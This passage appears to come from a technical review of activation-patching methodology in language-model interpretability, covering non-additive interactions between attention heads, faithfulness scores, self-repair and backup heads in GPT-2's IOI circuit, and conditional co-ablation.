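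Divergence does not invalidate an experiment if the unnatural part of a patch lies in directions that the later layers ignore, because the output is the same as it would be without that part. Divergence can be misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs.

Grant and colleagues build an example in which four activations feed three ReLU neurons, and a positive total means class A. The third neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural input. Adding the mean difference between the classes raises h₁ and h₂ by 0.5 and lowers h₄ by 0.5. When applied to the class B activations (0, 0, 1, 0), this changes the answer to A, as intended, but only by activating the third neuron, which natural inputs never do.

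This example also shows a three-way interaction. Making any one or any two of the three changes leaves the total at 0, while making all three raises it to 0.5.

A patch can also have no visible effect until something else changes. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and an additional context signal. A signal of 0.8 does not produce class C in an ordinary run, but after the patch any signal above 0.75 does.

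This makes a failed joint test hard to interpret. The high-level model may have omitted a mechanism that the network uses on ordinary inputs, or the swap may have activated one that it never uses. The adder is an example of the second case, because it computes a + b correctly on every input and its XOR term is active only after a double swap. Y = A + B is a correct explanation of the adder's ordinary behaviour but gives the wrong prediction when someone changes both components, and a bound on joint interventions has to cover the result of 3.

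#### Reducing divergence

Grant and colleagues added a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search to keep patched states closer to natural ones. The term pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this term reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On a synthetic task, they trained with a version of the term instead of the usual objective. Divergence along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

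Grant and colleagues note that lower divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The method also needs natural examples of the target combination. Swapping one variable often produces a combination that occurs in the data, but swapping many variables from different sources may produce one that no available input has, which leaves no natural state to use as a target.

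## Summed and joint effects measured on attention heads

A researcher can test additivity directly by patching each component alone and then all of them together, and comparing the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. Most of these comparisons involve attention heads. In some, the sum nearly equals the joint effect, while others revealed groups of heads that help in one context and harm in another.

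### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues made an early comparison using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" links the pronoun to the nurse, which is the stereotypical reading, and "was screaming" links it to the farmer. They divided the probability of the second continuation by that of the first and measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so an effect of 0.25 means the ratio rises by 25%. To patch a head, they ran the original sentence but gave the head the attention weights it has when the sentence ends in "he".

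Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the effects of single attention heads with the joint effect of all heads in five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They found differences of 0.7% to 11.3% and concluded that heads act mostly independently.

In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues also built a set greedily, adding at each step the head that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144. If effects add, the effects of the other 134 heads must sum to roughly zero, and many of those heads did reduce the joint effect. A large set can therefore have almost no joint effect even when some of its subsets have considerable ones. They also note that the joint effect was neither monotone nor submodular, so the bounds that assume these properties would not have applied even here.

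#### Neurons and the ratio scale

The neuron results look very different. Vig and colleagues used 2,873 short prompts such as "The nurse said that" and patched neurons at the profession word with the values they take when that word is "man" or "woman". Patching every neuron at that position is equivalent to changing the word itself. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of the sum we would expect if many small shifts in the logit difference added up.

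| Model | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Sum expected from additive logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint effect is 19 to 78 times the sum of the individual effects, and Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. But the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so when logit shifts add, their effects on the ratio multiply. In GPT-2 small, a joint effect of 112.3 means that the ratio grows by a factor of 113.3, a shift of 4.7 logits. If thousands of neurons each contributed a small part of this shift, their proportional effects would sum to about 4.7, close to the measured sum of 4.0. This calculation ignores variation between prompts, but it shows that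 most of the gap could arise without any interaction in the logits.

#### Why the heads looked additive

The head experiment used a much milder intervention. The two sentences differed only in a pronoun at the end, so the activations at all earlier positions were identical in both runs. The patch changed where the pronoun attended but not the content at those positions. The curvature bound implies that such small changes interact only slightly. The effects were also small. In GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by 25%, or 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, and over such a short range changes in the ratio and its logarithm are nearly proportional.

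### Knocking out the IOI circuit and the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested prompt pairs that differ more. They paired 1,000 IOI prompts with versions containing three unrelated names and replaced whole head outputs at every token position. The table repeats the three noising effects needed to calculate the interaction between the circuit and the other heads.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
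|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The two groups' separate effects sum to 6.19, but their joint effect is 3.68. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum, which is −2.52 (computed from unrounded values), with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08. It equals the change in the effect of noising the other heads, which lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is noised.

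This matters for faithfulness scores. Measured as a gap, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.44 logits, the joint effect of everything outside it. Taking noised heads as the "everything ablated" baseline, the ratio version gives

(3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61,

so the circuit alone preserves 61% of the behaviour that depends on heads. One could equally ask how much of that behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, which gives 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29, or 129%. If the two groups' effects added, these scores would be equal. In general, their difference is the negative of the interaction divided by the effect of ablating everything, here 2.51 / 3.68 = 0.68. Someone who had run only the whole-model and circuit knockouts and assumed additivity would have predicted that noising the other 118 heads improves the output by 1.07 logits, when in fact it worsens it by 1.44.

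### Rankings from noising and denoising

The same problem affects scores for single heads. The difference between a head's noising and denoising effects is its interaction with the rest of the model, so the two methods can rank heads differently if interactions are large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

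| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
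| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small use the same model and task, so the fall from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the change in corrupted prompt. The gender-bias figure is lower than one might expect from Vig and colleagues' data, where a line fitted to the two kinds of effect had a slope of 1.04. That fit gave most weight to heads with large effects, whereas a rank correlation gives equal weight to the order of the many heads with near-zero effects.

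A high correlation is not evidence that heads add to each other, as the chain in which B copies A shows.

#### Heads that each ranking misses

The following heads from the IOI circuit show how much the rankings differ. Rank 1 is the most positive effect among all 144 heads, and rank 144 is the most negative.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
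| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

Denoising finds the name movers, whose clean output contains the right name and raises its score wherever a researcher inserts it. Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and a restored signal about repetition has nothing to act on. Of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, denoising places only head 5.5 in the top 26, while noising places all nine there. Noising underrates the name movers and the four backup heads that behave like them, which fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to 15–128 under noising.

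Keeping the top 26 heads would recover 19 of the 26 circuit heads with noising and 14 with denoising. The two lists together would contain 23 of the circuit heads. The three missing heads, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have negative effects in both directions, so ranking by absolute effect size would find them.

The choice of corrupted prompt can change these results. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the noising ranking almost matches the denoising one and leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The two rankings can therefore agree even when both omit the same mechanism.

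### Serial dependency and conditional harm

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between pairs of heads, which show where the non-additivity comes from. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The two groups work in series, because the S-inhibition heads act on the signal from the detectors.

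The largest interaction is between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Their single effects are 1.08 and 1.21, which sum to 2.30 before rounding, but their joint effect is only about 1.79. Head 5.5's effect therefore falls by almost half when head 8.6 is already noised. The interactions between head 5.5 and all four S-inhibition heads sum to −1.01, nearly cancelling its single effect. If there were no interactions among three or more heads, noising all four would leave head 5.5 with an effect of about 0.07. The nine detectors as a group show the same pattern, with single effects that sum to 3.42 and interactions with the S-inhibition heads that sum to −3.49.

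The S-inhibition heads interact in the opposite way with the two negative name movers. The interactions are positive for all eight pairs, from +0.11 to +0.63. Noising head 8.6 halves the harm that each negative name mover does, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. This is probably because S-inhibition directs the negative name movers towards "Mary" as well, and they then lower the logit of that name.

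In both cases, a later head depends on an earlier one. If the later head is helpful, removing the earlier head reduces the later head's positive effect, so the interaction is negative. If the later head is harmful, removing the earlier head brings the later head's negative effect closer to zero, so the interaction is positive. Identifying the relationship between two heads therefore requires the signs of their single effects as well as the sign of the interaction.

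#### Cancellation inside the circuit

The published single effects of the 26 circuit heads sum to 5.66 logits, and their joint effect is 4.75. The difference is −0.91, or 19% of the joint effect. The effects could look approximately additive because negative and positive interactions mostly cancel. The 44 pairs just described contain −3.49 logits of negative interaction and +2.62 of positive interaction, which sum to −0.87.

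The remaining 281 pairs and all larger interactions must then total about −0.04, although some of them are large too. Noising the three name movers changes head 10.7's effect from −1.25 to +0.27, an interaction of +1.52 between that head and the group, which other interactions must offset. A sum can therefore come within 20% of the joint effect for the whole circuit but have a much larger error for a subset that contains the interactions of one sign without those of the other.

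Each head's denoising effect also varies between prompt pairs, which the averages over prompts do not show. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of this effect is larger than its average.

### Every subset of ten heads

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested every subset of ten heads that cover five roles in the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 small with each of the 1,024 subsets mean-ablated and averaged the logit difference over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. This took about 21 minutes on one processor.

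For each head, they calculated its marginal effect in all 512 contexts, meaning every combination of the other nine heads kept or ablated. They then divided the largest marginal effect into three parts:

- The unique part is the smallest marginal effect in any context.
- The redundant part is the effect with the other nine heads ablated, minus the unique part.
- The synergistic part is the largest marginal effect, minus the effect with the other nine ablated.

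Head 8.6 had a unique part of 0.32, a redundant part of 0.15 and a synergistic part of 1.35, which add up to its largest effect, 1.82 logits. Its effect varied almost sixfold with the state of the other nine heads. The effect of name mover 9.6 ranged from −1.21 to +0.19.

#### A telescoping bound from measured extremes

The telescoping bound requires these extremes. If a researcher ablates the ten heads one after another, each step changes the logit difference by an amount between that head's smallest and largest marginal effects. Adding the published extremes shows that ablating all ten lowers the logit difference by between −0.30 and 9.44 logits. This bound needs no assumption about interactions, but it is very wide for a task with an average logit difference of about 3.6. It also has no practical advantage here, because finding the extremes required running every subset, and those runs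 already give every joint effect.

The extremes identify six heads whose marginal effects are positive in every context: the four S-inhibition heads plus heads 5.5 and 3.0. Within this group the joint effect is monotone, and ablating all six must lower the logit difference by at least 1.47 logits. The other four heads harm the output in some contexts.

#### The same head in different contexts

Aghilar and colleagues take a head's ordinary patching score to be its effect when the other nine heads are ablated. They conclude that patching misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, whose scores are slightly negative. But most studies measure a head with the others intact, and these three heads rank 12th, 10th and 7th by Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising effects. The table combines both groups' measurements, including Aghilar and colleagues' extension to 26 heads.

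| State of the other heads | 8.6 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean (noising) | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| Nine other heads mean-ablated | 0.47 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| 25 other heads mean-ablated | 0.02 | 0.36 | −0.53 |
| Whole model on the corrupted prompt (denoising) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.58 |

Prompts and replacement values also differ between the rows, so not all of the variation comes from context. The results for head 9.9 differ because denoising inserts the output that the head produced in a complete clean run, when S-inhibition was directing its attention. In the ablation experiments, the head computes its output from a stream that lacks the S-inhibition signal. Keeping a head active is therefore a different intervention from restoring its clean output, even though both leave one head "on" while others are off.

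#### Synergy and redundancy between pairs

Aghilar and colleagues call it synergy when keeping two heads together adds more than the sum of what each adds separately. In terms of ablation, this is a negative interaction, because removing either head already removes the shared benefit. Their term for a positive interaction is redundancy. For each pair, they take the largest value of each kind over all contexts, then average these values over pairs with the same roles.

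| Pair of roles | Synergy (negative interaction) | Redundancy (positive interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first three rows agree in sign with the serial dependencies that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found, although the two groups used different replacement values. The fourth row fits the circuit's description, since duplicate-token and induction heads deliver the same signal by separate routes. In the 26-head extension, pairs of negative name movers and S-inhibition heads were labelled strongly redundant, which matches the positive interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured. The label "redundant" is misleading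 here, because these heads do different jobs and cannot replace each other.

The results for heads with the same role are less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe such pairs as mainly redundant, but their ten-head results show more synergy than redundancy for both S-inhibition heads and name movers. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy, at 0.158 against 0.148 for S-inhibition heads and 0.236 against 0.203 for name movers. The name-mover group in the larger set includes head 10.10, which Wang and colleagues classed as a backup. A search that samples only some subsets of the 26 heads can also miss the most extreme contexts.

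### Sycophancy heads in Gemma

*Gotta Catch them all* extends the comparison to a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and a less clearly defined behaviour. In 948 situations involving social pressure, the model played three characters, who agree with others out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict, respectively. Of the 96 heads ablated across six layers, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, and none was specific to either of those two.

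The warm character's heads fell into two groups. Ablating heads 22.9 and 22.3 together disrupted the output much more than ablating either alone, and the paper describes them as synergistic. In the other group, ablating a second head added little, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Ablating all of the highest-priority heads for this character together produced less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer's output.

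The measure of disruption was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, and this limits what the results can establish. Comparing a pair with either head alone does not test additivity, because two heads with purely additive effects would also do more together than separately. The sum is not a reliable baseline either. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared length, so if the heads' logit shifts add, then

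√KL(joint) ≤ √KL(1) + √KL(2) + … + √KL(k).

If k heads have equal effects and do not interact in the logits, their joint divergence can range from zero to k times the sum of their single divergences. A joint divergence above this upper limit would be evidence of interaction, provided the changes were small enough for the approximation to hold.

### Corruption, replacement values and metrics

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale of additivity.

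| Experiment | Replacement | Metric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, GPT-2 models | Attention weights from a prompt with another pronoun | Probability ratio | All heads against the sum |
| IOI, GPT-2 small, 1,000 pairs | Head outputs from a prompt with other names | Logit difference | Pairs of heads, and the circuit against the rest |
| IOI, GPT-2 small, ten heads | Average head outputs | Logit difference | All 1,024 subsets |
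| Sycophancy, Gemma-2-9B-it | Ablated head outputs | KL divergence | Selected pairs and groups |

The main conflict is that heads were nearly additive in the gender-bias experiment but interacted strongly on IOI. The choice of prompts probably explains much of it, since exchanging the names on IOI brings noising and denoising back into close agreement. However, that comparison concerns each head's interaction with the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report interactions between heads only for prompts with unrelated names, so we do not know whether the S-inhibition heads and the detectors would become additive if the names were exchanged instead. The gender-bias experiment also compared only one set, all the heads together, so it could not have detected interactions that cancel as they do in the IOI circuit.

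The choice between averages and patched values seems to matter less, at least on the greater-than task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between six pairs of early MLP layers with both methods. The signs agreed for all six pairs, and the values differed by less than 0.05 logits. The interaction between layers 2 and 3 was +0.134 with averages and +0.087 with patched values. Both methods took their replacements from prompts with the year ending in 01, so the test does not cover averages over more varied text. Averages also provide no denoising effect to compare with, because no actual input produces them.

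Zero ablation is a larger change than mean ablation because it also removes the constant output, which later components may rely on. *Gotta Catch them all* measures this difference by dividing each head's divergence under zero ablation by its divergence under mean ablation.

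## Self-repair: components that matter only after others are removed

Many interactions in the IOI circuit arise because one head depends on another and contributes less when that other head is ablated. In self-repair, by contrast, later components compensate for an ablated one. This makes the sum of the single effects smaller than the joint effect, so the sum cannot serve as an upper bound.

### Preemption and overdetermination

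Mueller explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several simultaneous causes that are each sufficient. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers.

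In both cases, the bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, because the other rock is enough to break it. Only removing both saves the bottle, which is the pattern of an OR gate under noising.

Mueller argues that neural networks are prone to redundant causation because many neurons in a layer act at once and some have similar effects. For example, two neurons may both activate a third whose response levels off, so ablating either one alone changes little. Researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, so they would discard both neurons even if their effects were not exactly zero. Intervening on one component at a time therefore systematically misses redundant causes. If a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will overlook those kinds more often.

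Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination. Mueller points out that a researcher can ablate the components already found and look for others that take over. This works if the others replace only part of the lost effect. If they replace all of it, ablating the preempting component alone also has no effect, so the researcher has no component to start from. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where similar components usually each add a measurable amount. Preemption, however, was already known from the IOI circuit.

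### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking for name movers they might have missed. They ablated the three they knew, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. With those three ablated, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and selected the eight with the largest effects.

Of these eight heads, four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to track and copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff for inclusion at a 2% effect on the logit difference, a threshold they called arbitrary.

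A faithfulness test would not have revealed the backups. A simplified circuit without them or the negative name movers came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the complete 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by ablating the same heads in the circuit and the full model and comparing the outputs. When they ablated whole groups of heads, the full model did much better than the simplified circuit. The 26-head circuit passed this test, but a greedy search found other sets of heads whose ablation made the circuit's output differ from the model's by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

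Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout switches off random activations during training, which could favor models that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath et al. conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness and could lead to self-repair without dropout.

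"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention or MLP layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. For each layer, it compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed.

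For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though disruption to later layers could have made it larger. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. In the intact model, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the preferred token. They compensated by lowering it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

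At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Direct effect and compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They used resample ablation, which inserts the head's output from an unrelated text, and measured

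self-repair = fall in the head's direct effect − fall in the correct token's logit.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In tests on several model families, mostly using a million tokens each, many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every family. These tests measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

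The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded what the head had contributed, so the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that hardly predicted the result of ablating them. A researcher therefore cannot correct single effects by a fixed factor, such as assuming the model always repairs 70% of the damage.

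#### Normalisation

Part of the repair requires no later head or MLP. The last layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, which reduces the scale and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, then for a head with no later components to influence,

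change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%. The effect of normalisation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct logit. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

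#### Erasure and backup

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons that partly offset the head's contribution, and do so less when the head is ablated. A few neurons often account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer repaired at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved vary between prompts.

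Repair by an eraser has different consequences for a joint ablation than repair by a backup. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit. An eraser subtracts 0.7 when P is active and does nothing when P is absent. A backup does nothing when P is active and adds 0.7 when P is absent.

| Later component | Clean output | Effect of ablating P | Effect of ablating the later component | Joint effect | Interaction |
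|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Backup | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.7 |

In both cases P has a direct effect of 1, a total effect of 0.3 and a self-repair of 0.7. Ablating the eraser along with P adds nothing to the effect of ablating P alone, while ablating the backup along with P adds another 0.7. One component's self-repair therefore does not determine the joint effect.

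### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups by picking out heads whose ablation effects grow after the removal of a chosen set.

Let d(u) be the change in all the output logits when they ablate head u in the intact model, and d(u | S) the change when they ablate u after removing the set S. The score is

score(u) = M(d(u | S)) − M(d(u)).

M measures the size of a change v in the logits. For one prompt,

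M(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, pᵢ is the clean probability of token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. Gong and colleagues then average over prompts. M is zero if every logit shifts by the same amount, since this leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it gives more weight to tokens that the model considers likely. The score requires neither a right answer nor a gradient.

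In the exact decomposition, d(u | S) − d(u) is the sum of the interactions of every order between u and the removed heads. Computing this sum takes two measurements per candidate, regardless of how many heads S contains, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

M squares the changes, so the score differs from the sum of interactions. For a single logit with M(v) = v², a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.4 has a total interaction of 0.3 and a score of 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. A harmful head whose effect moves from −0.4 to 0.1 has a larger total interaction of 0.5 but a score of 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15. The score measures how much an effect grows in size, so a component that interacts strongly with the removed set can still rank low.

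#### Recovering the documented backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers by setting their outputs to zero, then ranked the other 141 heads in several ways on 96 IOI prompts. The table gives each ranking's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Name movers removed? | AUC |
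|---|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | No | 0.665 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | No | 0.93 |
| Effect after removal, without subtracting the intact effect | Yes | 0.758 |
| Pairwise interactions with the name movers only | Yes | 0.927 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement over the single-ablation ranking comes from comparing the two states. Interactions among three or more heads add little here, since pairwise interactions alone reach 0.927. But the pairwise method took about twice as many runs, because it measured each candidate with each name mover separately.

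The activity-based ranking uses only the intact model, correlating the size of each head's output with that of the name movers across prompts. It does almost as well as conditional co-ablation, so likely backups can be detected without removing heads. This is consistent with the proof about dormant backups, because the ranking compares heads with one another.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backups appear in the top eight of the ranking. The labels also come from a closely related experiment, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of dormant heads from attention patterns and copying behaviour in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on it, compared with 0.444 for single ablation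 and 0.955 for similarity of activity.

### Removing the name movers and backups together

Ablating the two groups separately and then together gives the clearest evidence against additivity. The intact model has a logit difference of 2.57 on these prompts, and the table shows how much each ablation lowers it.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
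| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of ablating all 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their single effects, while the effects in random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Within each group, the joint effect is slightly below the sum of the single effects, so the excess comes from the interaction between the name movers and the backups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Ablating the backups has an effect of 0.30 when the name movers are present and 1.02 when they are absent.

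These figures violate the assumption of diminishing marginal effects, under which the joint effect could be at most 0.67. Testing each group as a whole would not have been enough either, because the two groups' effects sum to only 0.58.

In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. When the name movers are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups gain 1.11 logits and the other heads gain 1.16, so about half of the compensation comes from outside the documented backup group. Some of it probably comes from the negative name movers, since the effect of head 10.7 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are patched.

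### Testing whether the selected heads carry the repair

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any important heads might disturb a model enough to make late heads look like backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in layer depth, damage to the task and total change in the output. They then removed each of the 16 closest matches in turn on new prompts. The average AUC for finding the backups was about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 when the real name movers were removed. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much the output changes.

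They also tested whether the selected heads cause the repair by removing the name movers and freezing selected heads at their clean outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight documented backup heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though this result varied widely.

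A large loss in the freezing test does not prove that the frozen heads are backups. The top eight heads in the best gradient-based ranking included no documented backups, yet freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. One likely reason is that freezing can also preserve a head's harmful effect. If a head such as 10.7 normally stops opposing the right answer once the name movers are gone, holding it at its clean output makes it continue to oppose that answer. As in the erasure example, such a head contributes to the repair without substituting for the missing component.

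In another test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers together with the eight selected heads and compared the output with that from ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones. This improvement is modest, since the documented knockout itself lowers the logit difference by 1.30. The KL divergence between the output distributions was 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads. Conditional co-ablation thus finds heads that participate in the repair, but the set it selects is not a substitute for the documented one.

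### Evidence from other models and components

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They removed four induction heads together with ten heads selected by their method, and measured how much this damaged the model's prediction of repeated tokens. Across the eight models, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when ten random heads replaced the selected ones.

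The experiment does not show that conditional measurement was necessary. Averaged over model families, a gradient-based ranking from the intact models had a slightly higher factor, 6.86 against 6.70. Gong and colleagues also did not compare the damage with the sum of single effects in these models, so the results do not show how far additivity fails there.

They also tested how well the score predicts each head's contribution to the repair in GPT-2 small. They removed four kinds of circuit heads, each on three types of prompt, and froze the remaining heads one at a time. The rank correlation between the score and the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

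MLP layers, like attention heads, can compensate for one another. Earlier research on GPT-2 small's circuit for the greater-than task described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain, in which each layer relies on those before it. A chain alone would produce only negative interactions, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions between layer 2 and each of layers 1 and 3. They concluded that layer 2 partly compensates for each of them.

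### Which backup heads compensate?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured each IOI backup separately. Surprisingly, three of the four backups that behave like name movers hardly gained any effect when the name movers were patched. The table gives the effect of noising each head in the intact model and after the name movers have also been noised.

| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Effect in the intact model | Effect after patching the name movers | Change |
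|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Copies the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
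| 11.2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

The eight changes sum to +1.06 logits, but heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for 0.86 of this. Similar behaviour therefore poorly predicts which heads compensate.

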